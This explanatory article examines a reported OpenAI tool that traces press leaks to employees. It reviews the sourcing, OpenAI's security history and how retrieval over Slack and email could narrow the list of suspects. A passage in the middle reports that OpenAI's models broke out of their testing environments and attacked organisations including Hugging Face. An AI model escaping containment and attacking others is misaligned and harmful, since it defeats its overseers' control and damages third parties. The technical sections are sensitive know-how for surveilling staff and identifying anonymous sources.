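# OpenAI's reported use of a custom ChatGPT to find employees who leak to the press

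## What did The Information report about OpenAI's leak-tracing tool?

In February 2026 The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported that OpenAI's security team uses a special version of ChatGPT to suggest who may have leaked internal information to the press. The reporter, Stephanie Palazzolo, relied on one unnamed source, and her report is still the only evidence that the tool exists. It was almost certainly published by 11 February, California time, because the Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Faces Internal Conflict Over Adult Content Feature* repeated it in Seoul on 12 February, and most of the Korean working day falls on the previous date in San Francisco.

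OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, which is a program that learns to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. By July 2026 ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users, according to internal OpenAI figures that The Information obtained. Slack is a workplace messaging app where people write to each other directly or in channels, which are shared conversations about a project, team or subject.

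In a July 2025 column in The Information, Palazzolo called Slack "the glue that holds OpenAI together". Former employees had told the site that everyone at the company, which then had 3,000 people, used it constantly to discuss their work. That is an impression, and nobody seems to have published a figure for how much of OpenAI's business passes through the app. But if the former employees are roughly right, anyone who can search all of OpenAI's Slack can search most of what its staff tell each other in writing.

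### The reported procedure

The fullest retelling is *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, from the AI news site The Decoder, which attributes the account to "a person familiar with the matter". When a news story about OpenAI's internal operations appears, someone on the security team feeds its text into the tool, which has access to internal documents and to employees' Slack and email messages. The tool identifies files or channels that contain the published information, then shows who had access to them.

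As a hypothetical example, suppose a newspaper reports that OpenAI has moved a product launch from March to June. The security team pastes the article into the tool, which finds a planning document and two Slack channels that mention the June date. Sixty people could open at least one of the three, so those sixty are the tool's answer, or a starting point for one.

So the tool first identifies a place where the leaked information was kept, and it points to people only through their connection to that place. This is more modest than the headlines about "hunting leakers" suggest. None of the retellings describes the tool producing a single name or finding a message from an employee to a journalist, though a system that can read staff email could presumably look for such a message.

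OpenAI could quite plausibly build such a tool, since it had most of the parts about a year before the report. Palazzolo's July 2025 column described an earlier attempt to connect ChatGPT to Slack so that customers and OpenAI's own employees could reach their Slack messages and files from the chatbot. In early 2025, OpenAI's engineers were working on that connection alongside ones for Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and some customers got to test the Slack search. Weeks before a planned March launch, managers told the engineers that the Slack part was no longer possible and gave no reason. The column was not about leaks, and a cancelled product is weak evidence about what a security team uses privately.

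### "Had access" or "access logs"?

The short retellings agree on the outline but differ on an important detail about access. The Decoder wrote that the tool shows who "had access" to the files and channels. The Asia Business Daily likewise described it as a way to track employees who had access to the information. Ben's Bites' *Source*, a link post that copies a one-sentence summary from the news aggregator Techmeme, instead describes a custom ChatGPT that "cross-references news articles with access logs".

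An access list records who may open a file or channel, while an access log records who opened it and when. If 400 people had permission to open the planning document with the June date, but only 35 did so in the two weeks before the article, the log would narrow the security team's search from 400 people to 35 and show when each of them opened it. On Slack, the list can be nearly useless because any regular member of a workspace can normally open its public channels. If the leaked fact appeared in one of those, nearly everyone at the company would have had access.

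The wording doesn't settle whether the tool uses logs of who opened a file or lists of who was able to open it. Whoever wrote the aggregator's line presumably had Palazzolo's article open, so "access logs" may come straight from her, but it may also be "who had access" shortened for a headline. "Had access" is also loose enough to cover people who actually opened a file. Both versions could be right if the tool finds the documents and the security team then pulls the logs, or if the tool consults lists for some systems and logs for others. The Decoder's wording is safer to rely on because it is the weaker claim. On that reading, the tool narrows the search to people who could have known, which is well short of evidence that any of them read the document, let alone passed it on.

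### What nobody has reported

Most of what a worried employee (or a lawyer) would want to know is missing from the public account.

- **The model.** A "special version" of ChatGPT might be a separately trained model, or it might be the ordinary one with a page of instructions and unusually broad permissions. The Decoder wrote that what makes it special isn't known, and offered as a clue an in-house data-analysis agent that OpenAI engineers had recently described.
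- **The start date.** The report puts the tool in use by February 2026. It could have been running for a week by then or for two years.
- **How often the security team uses it.** The procedure begins when a story appears, but that could mean every story about OpenAI or only the few that cause real damage.
- **Private messages.** "Slack messages" could mean channels alone, or it could include direct messages between two colleagues. Employees would probably see a large difference between the two.
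- **Who reviews the output.** Somebody has to decide what to do with a list of sixty people. Whether that is one investigator or a panel with a lawyer on it, and whether anyone checks the tool's matches by hand, is anybody's guess.
- **Results.** The Decoder and The Asia Business Daily both noted that it was unclear whether OpenAI had caught anyone this way. There have been later cases in which OpenAI accused staff of mishandling information, among them the one in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, from October 2026.

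OpenAI's own position is also unknown. None of the retellings includes a confirmation, a denial or a note that the company declined to comment. Sites that rewrite other outlets' scoops often drop the line about comment, so OpenAI may well have had the chance to respond. The company also has little reason to deny such a story even if the details are wrong, because an employee who believes the security team can trace an article back to a Slack channel will hesitate to talk to a reporter, whether or not the tool works well.

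The Asia Business Daily reported on the tool in the same article as the dismissal of the vice president who had led OpenAI's product policy team and had opposed a planned adult-content feature. The article quotes OpenAI only on the dismissal. The company said that the executive had made valuable contributions and that the departure was unrelated to the issues the executive had raised. The newspaper presented the two stories as parts of one controversy but reported no link between them, and nothing in the account of the tool suggests that it played any role in the dismissal.

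### Details that grew in the retelling

As the story spread, some writers added details. In *OpenAI Built a Surveillance Tool to Catch Leakers. The Tool Is ChatGPT*, a post on the programmers' blogging site DEV Community, Moth described 18 months of damaging leaks, each during a fundraising round or at a competitive moment, "so OpenAI built a tool". The post gives no source for this causal link, and the dates don't fit well. One of its examples, the leak about an OpenAI research project called Q*, reached the press in November 2023, more than two years before the report. The claim that these leaks led to the tool appears to be the blogger's own, though OpenAI has had leaks and wanting to stop them is the obvious motive for such a tool.

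Another rewrite changed the single source to several and said the tool scanned years of direct messages, matching an article's phrasing and project codenames against them. Again, there is no sign of where these details came from. Some may be true, but matching codenames is a sensible way to trace a leak, and a writer who knows how such systems generally work could guess at it without inside knowledge. Without attribution, readers can't tell a plausible guess from a reported fact, and the detail about direct messages is a guess about what employees would most like to know. The rewrites are therefore no use as evidence about the tool, and however many articles repeat Palazzolo's claim, it still rests on what one person told one reporter.

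### How much weight can one source bear?

The sourcing looks thin. "Familiar with the matter" is a stock phrase in business journalism, and it can describe either a member of the security team who has used the tool or a manager who has only heard about it. The Information sometimes describes its sources more precisely. On 15 February 2026, within days of the leak story, it reported that OpenAI was in advanced talks to hire Peter Steinberger, the founder of OpenClaw, an open-source project for running personal AI agents. Palazzolo was one of the three reporters on that story, which cited two people directly involved in the discussions. By the next day, TLDR AI (2026), a daily news digest, had reported that OpenClaw's creator would join OpenAI.

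Relying on one source isn't unusual for The Information. In the same week, it reported that the defence company Anduril was in talks to raise billions of dollars, citing "a person with knowledge of the plans". The July 2025 Slack column also relied on single unnamed sources for its main points.

The Information's record on OpenAI gives some reason to believe the story. The site reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was discussing a chip deal with Broadcom, and the two companies announced one in October 2025. OpenAI released a web browser that same month, nearly a year after The Information first wrote about it. Both reports made specific claims about secret plans that were later confirmed publicly, though the site itself chose to recall these examples, and a list of its mistaken reports would be just as useful.

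The Broadcom and browser stories were bound to be tested, because the deal and the browser would eventually either happen or not. But a story about how a security team works inside the company can stay unconfirmed indefinitely, and a reporter who got it slightly wrong might never find out. The site's good record on products and deals is therefore evidence that Palazzolo and her colleagues have real sources inside OpenAI and judge them well, but much weaker evidence that this source had the details right.

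The Information also has an unusually direct interest in this story, because it relies partly on what OpenAI employees tell it. In August 2025, just before OpenAI launched its GPT-5 model, The Information's newsletter conceded that its reporting might have lessened the impact of the event and added, in brackets, "sorry OpenAI!" That December, The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declared a "code red" over competition from Google. A day later it described a model codenamed Garlic, which OpenAI's chief research officer had told colleagues about the week before. If the tool exists, OpenAI's security team would feed stories like these into it to find The Information's sources.

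Reporters who depend on leaks have a stake in how the public sees leak investigations, and they may be inclined to believe the worst about them. They are also the people most likely to hear of one, because nervous sources have good reason to warn them. Palazzolo's opening line, which Ben's Bites also copied, was about trying "to break through the hype" and learn how people really use AI. She presented the tool as one more example of AI at work in an office, rather than as an exposé. That light framing makes exaggeration for effect a little less likely, but it may also mean that nobody at the site spent weeks trying to confirm the story.

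The claim is specific, and the method it describes is technically easy and something any large company with a leak problem might try. It is therefore reasonable to think that OpenAI's security team has used ChatGPT in roughly this way, but each detail is much less certain, especially the access logs. If the aim was to stop leaks to The Information, it hasn't obviously worked. Months later, in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati were still reporting what Altman had told his staff at an internal question-and-answer session.

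## Why was OpenAI trying to find leakers?

OpenAI hasn't publicly explained the tool, so its motives have to be inferred from what it stands to lose and how it has handled earlier leaks. Its statements about security mostly concern hackers and hostile governments. But the reported procedure starts with a published news story, so it is unlikely to catch a spy, who would have no reason to give OpenAI's research to a newspaper. Security teams often treat both spying and leaking to the press as insider risk, the risk that someone with legitimate access misuses or discloses information. The damage depends heavily on what gets out and who receives it.

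### What could OpenAI lose?

The worst loss would be a set of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Someone with a copy could run the model without paying to train it and could try to remove its safeguards, and OpenAI couldn't get the copy back. In 2024, some people in the industry still weren't very worried about this. That June, Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told The New York Times that her company's latest technology probably wouldn't do great harm in someone else's hands. The article also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

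That answer looks worse now. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), another Times story reprinted by Business Standard, describes what happened. Anyone who stole the weights would now have software that can break into other companies' systems. Weights are clearly a security matter, but nobody leaks them through a news article, so a tool that starts from articles does almost nothing to protect them.

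Research methods are easier to leak, because a good idea can fit in a Slack message. A competitor who learns how OpenAI trained a model can skip months of failed experiments, and if that competitor works for a hostile government, the leak is also a security problem. News stories seldom contain that much detail, but rival labs can still learn from them which line of research OpenAI finds promising. A story about an unreleased project therefore falls somewhere between a security problem and a commercial one.

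Leaked product plans cause OpenAI commercial harm and some embarrassment. A rival can bring its own launch forward, and OpenAI loses the surprise. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, described in a blog post regularly reading news about the company in the press before OpenAI had announced it to its own staff. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* quotes the post at length.

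OpenAI seems to have guarded its finances more carefully. French-Owen mentioned separate Slack workspaces for revenue and "burn" (how fast the company spends cash), and Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI's Slack-driven evolution* relays the description of them as "closely guarded". With a stock market listing in prospect, a bad number in the press could lower what investors will pay. That would be serious for OpenAI's shareholders, but it wouldn't make anyone less safe.

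Leaks can also reveal internal disputes. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The Times saw the emails and reported what they said in September 2026, in an article that Business Standard reprinted. This information is useless to a hacker. It was very embarrassing for OpenAI, but the public also learned from it how a real security failure came about, so the embarrassment is a poor argument for keeping it secret.

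The information reporters most want from OpenAI's employees is mostly the least useful to a foreign spy. So if the tool works as described, its main use is probably to protect OpenAI's plans and reputation. OpenAI could fairly reply that an employee who breaks the rules for a reporter might also break them for a competitor, and that it wants to identify that employee before that happens. But people usually have quite different motives for talking to a reporter than for helping a competitor.

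### The 2023 intrusion

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was, they believed, a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

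News of the intrusion stayed inside the company for about 15 months. The New York Times reported it on 4 July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident, in the article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser carried. This leak would have been very hard to trace because OpenAI had announced the intrusion to the whole company, so a search for people who knew about it would have returned nearly everyone who worked there at the time.

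The hacker couldn't get to the models, which OpenAI kept on separate systems, but learned about parts of their design by reading what employees had written to each other. Some employees began to worry that China could do the same, and the incident started an argument inside OpenAI about how seriously it took security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on making sure that future AI systems don't cause serious harm, was one of the people who pressed the issue.

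### Q* and the dismissals of April 2024

The next big loss was a press leak about Q*, an internal research project connected with reasoning. Reports on the project appeared in November 2023, the month OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. In April 2024, The Decoder called the Q* leak the only major one from OpenAI in the recent past.

That same April, OpenAI fired two researchers, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. Woo and Palazzolo broke the news in The Information, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing one person with knowledge of the situation. According to Silicon UK's summary of the report, the dismissals followed an internal investigation, so OpenAI was already looking for leakers nearly two years before anyone reported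 that it used ChatGPT to do so.

Woo and Palazzolo wrote that it wasn't clear what the two had leaked. The Decoder speculated that it might have been Q*, since one man worked on reasoning and the other on safety, and a project that improved a model's reasoning would presumably interest both. This guess is based only on their jobs, and the same reasoning must apply equally well to many other people at OpenAI.

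Aschenbrenner's own account concerns a security memo rather than Q*. He sent it to the board after the intrusion, arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said the company's leaders were very unhappy about the memo, apparently because the board then "hassled" them about security. The human resources department gave him an official warning over it.

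OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner several months later. Aschenbrenner had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do anything a human brain can, and had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. "That's the leak," Aschenbrenner said in a podcast interview quoted by NDTV, which also quoted Aschenbrenner as saying that sharing such a document was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". By Aschenbrenner's account, the company also said outright that the earlier memo was why it chose dismissal over another warning.

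OpenAI denies that the memo led to Aschenbrenner's departure. Spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". Bourgeois added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, including those about the intrusion, and that it had dealt with the intrusion and reported it to the board before he joined. In the statement as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser printed it, Bourgeois doesn't specify what Aschenbrenner leaked.

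It's hard to choose between the two accounts on this evidence. Aschenbrenner's is detailed and first-hand, but he was explaining the loss of his own job, and the conversations took place in private. OpenAI's denial is one sentence from a spokesperson, and the company had an obvious reason to avoid saying that it had punished him for a warning about security. Both accounts may describe the same decision. If managers considered sharing the document the offence, but punished it more severely because of his earlier memo, OpenAI could say that the memo didn't cause the dismissal while Aschenbrenner could say that it did. Aschenbrenner, an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman, also called the dismissal politically motivated. Much less is public about Izmailov's case.

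One detail changed as the story spread. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, attributed to The Information the claim that Aschenbrenner had allegedly leaked "to journalists". The opening sentence of Woo and Palazzolo's report mentions no journalists, and Aschenbrenner described sending a document to researchers. If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI's idea of a leak was broad enough to include asking outside experts for comments, and a tool that starts from news stories would never have found this one. (OpenAI got into a separate dispute in 2024 over the exit agreements it had departing staff sign.)

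### Tighter access in 2025

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited what its employees could see, tightened controls on sensitive information and begun vetting staff more thoroughly. The changes sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that January, according to SiliconANGLE's summary of the report, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). DeepSeek allegedly trained that model on ChatGPT's output, a technique called distillation.

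DeepSeek is an odd reason for restricting employees, though, because distillation needs only the answers a model gives its users. A company can do it as a customer, without help from anyone at OpenAI. The episode may well have frightened OpenAI's managers into acting sooner, but they aimed most of their measures at other dangers. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it wasn't responding to any specific breach, as City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* noted, and that it was investing heavily in security and privacy because it wanted to lead the industry.

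The new rules covered both information and buildings. The Decoder listed several from the same report:

- Employees could see only the projects for which they had specific clearance, a practice known as "information tenting".
- OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved an internet connection, in order to protect the model weights.
- Staff had to pass biometric checks (which identify people by a physical trait such as a fingerprint), and data centres tightened their entry rules.

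OpenAI used tenting for o1, a reasoning model codenamed Strawberry. People working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who had access to the project. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, so the practice is older than the report that describes it.

In August 2025 OpenAI also hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, had joined its board the year before. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which again draws on the Financial Times, reports that by November 2026 the company had also recruited from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". People with this background know how to investigate leaks as well as catch spies. The article gives catching spies as the purpose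 of the measures.

OpenAI's growth made all this more urgent. During French-Owen's year there, it grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000, and by the end about 70% of the staff had joined after French-Owen. A company of a few hundred can rely on people knowing and trusting each other, but that is much harder when most of them are new.

The restrictions didn't stop leaks to the press. The Information published stories about Altman's "code red" and the Garlic model five months after the Financial Times described tenting. The continued leaks would have given OpenAI good reason to look for a way to trace stories after publication. The timing is consistent with OpenAI using the tool for this reason, but nobody has reported that it did.

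### What Reuters found in November 2026

Reuters published the most detailed account of OpenAI's internal security on 3 November 2026, and AsiaOne ran it in Singapore as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). It appeared nine months after the report about the tool and shortly after OpenAI disclosed that it had found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room. However, much of it covers earlier years, so it describes the company at the time its security team was reportedly looking for leakers.

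Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees had been raising concerns about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They took those concerns to top executives and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. In their view, OpenAI's controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about its technology.

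Their main example was the code. OpenAI stored most of it in a single repository, which programmers call a monorepo, and anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones that had nothing to do with their own job. The repository was so dense and complicated that this may have put off some attackers in the past. AI agents can now search through that much material. (The same advance makes the reported tool practical, since an investigator looking for the source of a story also has far too much text to read.)

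OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where the five people said a determined intruder could still find important information. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), three sources also complained that researchers' changes to the internal tools for testing models didn't always go through a regular security review.

OpenAI disputed Reuters's overall picture more than its facts. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that OpenAI is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and spends heavily on protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. Widmann said recent measures "show that programme doing its job". The company said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. One of Reuters's sources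 agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI also said it now regularly reviews the testing tools.

The monorepo's existence is about as well established as anything in this story. French-Owen wrote under his own name in July 2025 that OpenAI used a "giant monorepo", and the programmer Willison (2025) quoted the passage in *Reflections on OpenAI*. OpenAI also took the monorepo's existence for granted in its reply to Reuters. It is much less certain how easily a foreign government could have exploited it. Five people is a small share of everyone who has worked at OpenAI, and those who complained about security for years are probably more willing than most to talk to a reporter about it. Radar Digital pointed out that their accounts don't show that these weaknesses caused any leak.

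Reuters also reported a change of course. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had taken charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems, and in August 2026 he reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to the work. Two people described the initiative, but only one gave the figure. The day before the Reuters article came out, OpenAI announced that 25% of its *product* engineers had taken part in a recent security sprint (a short, concentrated push), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). These are probably two descriptions of the same event, though OpenAI's makes it sound more temporary.

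OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an internal "code red" in which more than 250 people used the company's AI models to find and repair weaknesses in its software, closing 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. By the company's account, this sprint had little to do with catching leakers. It matters for leaks mainly because employees aren't the only people who can read what employees write. Independent researchers told the Times that bugs had let them view OpenAI's internal communications and that the company at first disregarded their warnings, Business Standard reported. An investigation that considers only people on an access list would miss anyone who got in that way.

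### Restrict access, or trace leaks afterwards?

OpenAI's internal openness was partly deliberate. French-Owen described a place where small groups started projects without asking permission and teams formed around whatever looked promising. This requires people to know what others are working on. Three or four prototypes of Codex, the company's coding assistant, were circulating before OpenAI settled on a launch, which then took just seven weeks. According to EconoTimes, Reuters reported that relatively open research helps OpenAI and Anthropic recruit and encourages creative work, while extra controls take up engineers' time and slow everyone down. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote about the competitive pressure in a post that AsiaOne quoted, saying that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

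The price of working this way is that every secret has a great many possible sources.

Restricting access beforehand is easiest to justify for model weights and research methods. It prevents a loss that nobody can reverse, and it works against a spy whose theft never appears in the news. It also spares OpenAI from searching everybody's messages after each story. But someone has to decide in advance what is sensitive, and people who can't see a project can't improve it or notice that it's dangerous. The two employees who complained about OpenAI's model testing could do so only because they knew how the tests worked.

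Tracing lets the company stay open and investigate only when something goes wrong. It can deal with leaks that no one thought to guard against, and the prospect of being caught may deter future ones. OpenAI has acted on breaches of its rules, most recently when it parted with three researchers in October 2026, as CBS News reported. But tracing starts after the damage is done, and it leaves every employee's messages open to investigation, including those of people who have leaked nothing.

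In practice the two methods depend on each other more than this suggests. Suppose OpenAI moves a research result from a channel that 3,000 people can open to a project with 40 members. A leak becomes less likely, and the tool becomes far more useful because there are fewer possible sources. French-Owen's remark about the press supports this. If reporters had a story before OpenAI announced it to the staff, the information probably came, directly or indirectly, from the fairly small group who already knew. Keeping that group small didn't prevent the leak, but it would have left an investigator with far fewer people to check.

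Restricting access does little to help OpenAI prevent leaks about internal disputes, because the people involved already know what they could tell a reporter. Tracing these leaks is easier than preventing them, because an email exchange between two worried employees and a few executives has only a handful of readers. The employees who raised the alarm would be the first suspects, whether or not they spoke to the press.

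## How can a chatbot trace a news story to the people who knew?

OpenAI hasn't published the tool's design, but programmers already know how to build everything the report describes. OpenAI has also written about another internal system that searches the company's Slack messages and documents. A leak-tracing tool could use these known methods, though the real one may skip some steps or do them differently.

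A hypothetical company of 4,000 people is developing a voice assistant, which its staff call Heron. A newspaper reports that the company has delayed the assistant until the autumn, that the assistant misunderstood a third of what children said to it in tests, and that the company is negotiating to rent a data centre in Denmark. The security team wants to know who could have told the reporter.

### Finding the documents behind the article

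The tool would first have to split the article into separate claims. News stories mix new information with background and analysts' comments, and a language model can pull out the three new facts and write each as a sentence that makes sense alone. The facts are probably in different files, and a search using the whole article would favour general documents about voice products and could easily miss a two-line message about Denmark.

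An investigator could then look for each fact by keyword. Google's Vault service lets authorised staff search an organisation's data by account, department, date or keyword, and combine words with operators such as AND and OR. A search for "Denmark AND lease" might find the data centre straight away. The delay would be harder to find, because the entry in the company's launch calendar reads "Heron GA slips to late Q3" (GA is "general availability", the day anyone can buy the product). That shares no important word with a sentence about delaying a voice assistant until the autumn. The investigator could try "postpone", "push back" and "slip", but would have to think of each one, and the more common words would bring up thousands of irrelevant messages.

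Embeddings get around this problem. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the lists position by position and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by their lengths so only direction counts. For lists of two numbers, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) score 0.96, a very close match, while (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) score 0. The company can embed its messages and files in advance. When an article appears, in the retrieval step, the tool only has to embed the three claims and fetch the stored passages with the highest scores.

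Embeddings can miss exact details that a keyword search would catch. "September" and "October" get similar numbers because their meanings are similar, but a leak investigator may care a great deal which month a document gives. A model that has never seen the company's codenames may also interpret the codename Heron as the bird. Engineers therefore often use both methods. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026), OpenAI's own system combines search by meaning with exact text matching. Exact matching would be especially useful when a reporter quotes an internal email word for word.

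Finding information in a company's everyday writing is difficult. In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a test from 39,190 synthetic Slack messages, documents, meeting transcripts and other items, with questions that required combining several of them. The best system's average score was only 32.96, mainly because the systems failed to find all the evidence they needed. These results are from June 2025, and current models would probably do much better. Tracing one fact is also easier than answering most of the test's questions.

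But a leak investigator needs to find every place where the fact appeared before publication. If the tool finds a memo about Denmark that 60 people could open but misses a Slack channel where someone mentioned the same fact to 900 people, the list of possible sources will be far too short.

### Does the document state the same fact?

Retrieval returns passages that resemble a claim, and some of them will be about something slightly different. A passage such as "Has anyone looked at data centres in Denmark?" would score highly against the newspaper's sentence, but it doesn't show that the person who wrote it knew of any negotiations. So a language model checks whether each of the few dozen highest-scoring passages for a claim states the fact.

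The chatbot also has to check when each message was written. On the morning a leak appears, employees paste the article into Slack and argue about it. Those messages will match the article better than anything else in the company, so a tool that ignored dates would trace the story to people who had just read it.

Edited documents complicate this check, because someone may have added the paragraph about Denmark to a January file after the article came out. The tool would need the file's version history. For Slack messages, Slack's *Using the Admin Oversight API* describes a way for the owners of a large customer's account to fetch a message together with its earlier versions, provided that the company's settings keep them. (An API is a connection through which one program can request data from another.)

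Nobody has published figures on how much this reading step helps with leaks, but there are some for a related problem. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tried to match accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, to LinkedIn profiles after removing names, links and other direct identifiers. Their system extracted personal details from the posts, used embeddings to find likely profiles, had a language model compare the best candidates and then gave each match a confidence score. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of proposed matches were correct, embedding search alone found 4.4% of the true pairs, and adding the model's comparison raised this to 45.1%.

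Those percentages don't carry over to leaks. The researchers were matching people rather than facts, they assumed that every account had a matching profile, and people who had once linked to their own LinkedIn page weren't trying very hard to hide. But the two-step method probably does carry over, with embeddings narrowing a huge amount of text to a short list with little compute, and careful reading of that list then greatly improving the results.

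Cost may matter even more than accuracy. In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile for an agent that searched the web for the person's identity. They argued that models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly lower the price. If leak investigations become cheaper in a similar way, a security team that once investigated only the most damaging stories could investigate every story about the company.

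### OpenAI's data agent

On 29 January 2026, about two weeks before The Information's report, OpenAI published a description of a system that already does much of this for other purposes. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an AI agent that answers employees' questions about the company's data, such as how many people used ChatGPT in a given week. At the time, OpenAI's data platform held more than 600 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) in 70,000 datasets and had more than 3,500 internal users. Many of its tables looked nearly identical, and analysts could spend hours working out which one to use. By May 2026, the platform had grown to 1,500 petabytes in 90,000 datasets, according to ByteByteGo.

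The agent draws on six layers of context to choose the right table and interpret it:

1. Technical descriptions of each table and a history of how people have queried it.
2. Notes on the tables written by employees who know them well.
3. Information that the coding assistant Codex gets by reading the code that produces each table.
4. "Institutional knowledge" from Slack, Google Docs and Notion, an app for shared notes and documents.
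5. Corrections saved from earlier conversations.
6. Live queries to the data platform, for when the other layers are missing something or out of date.

The fourth layer is the one that resembles the reported tool. It covers product launches, technical failures and internal codenames, so an agent with this layer would probably learn that Heron is a voice assistant. OpenAI stores copies of the documents with their embeddings and permissions, and a retrieval service fetches relevant passages when someone asks a question.

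Xu and colleagues gave the example of an employee who asked why the use of connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services, had dipped in December. The agent replied that usage only appeared to dip because a fault that began on 13 November had caused OpenAI's systems to undercount it. Finding that explanation in the company's records is similar to finding the document behind a sentence in a newspaper.

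This is presumably why The Decoder suggested that the agent's design could be used to trace leaks. Some details fit fairly well. Employees can reach the agent from OpenAI's internal ChatGPT app, and "a special version of ChatGPT" would be a natural description of a chatbot that can search the company's Slack. Emma Tang, who leads the team that built the agent, told VentureBeat that it runs on GPT-5.2 with no extra training. If the leak-tracing tool is similar, its access to data is probably what makes it special.

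Two engineers built the agent in three months, and AI wrote more than 70% of the code. A security team could have commissioned something similar without a project so large that many employees would have heard about it.

None of this shows that the two systems are related. The engineers' post is about data analysis and doesn't mention leaks. It also doesn't list email among the agent's sources, although the leak-tracing tool can reportedly read it. The Decoder suggests a link because the systems are similar, but the similarity isn't very surprising, since almost anyone building a chatbot to answer from company documents in early 2026 would have used embeddings and retrieval.

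According to Tang, the agent tended to be overconfident and would start its analysis as soon as it found a table that looked right. Tang's team got better results by instructing it to compare more candidates first. A leak-tracing tool with the same tendency would stop at the first document that contained the leaked fact, and the people who could open that document might have had nothing to do with the leak.

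### Searching across everyone's permissions

The data agent in its published form would be poorly suited to tracing leaks, because it shows employees only what they are already allowed to see. Xu and colleagues called its access to data "strictly pass-through", meaning it has no wider permissions than the person using it. Tang said it always uses the employee's personal token, the credential that determines what someone can open. The retrieval service for Slack messages and documents also checks permissions, so an engineer who asks about Denmark won't get passages from a confidential memo.

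A leak investigator needs to search messages and files beyond their own access. The leaked fact may have come from a private channel that no one on the security team belongs to, and with ordinary permissions the investigator wouldn't know the channel existed. So the tool would need either an account that can read nearly everything or its own copy of the company's messages and files.

Companies can make that copy with Slack's Discovery API, which lets the owners of an organisation on an Enterprise plan export messages and files from every workspace, going back to the day each workspace began. An app using the ordinary method can read only the channel history it has permission to see, according to Salesforce, which owns Slack. Slack restricts the Discovery API to security and compliance, and most customers connect it to software from an approved supplier. Salesforce training material says a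 technically able company can also write its own software for it. OpenAI could do that, though nobody has reported that it did. Google Vault provides a similar organisation-wide search for email and documents held by Google.

Turning the data agent into a leak-tracing tool could take quite a small change. The agent's store keeps permissions alongside each document so that the retrieval service can check whether a particular employee may read it. Someone who can query the store without that check can do the reverse and list every employee who may read a particular document. OpenAI keeps the permissions to protect confidential documents, but an investigator would want the same access lists.

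### Who could open it, and who did?

If the tool finds the documents, it must then fetch their access lists and any access logs it uses. How much these records reveal depends on the app.

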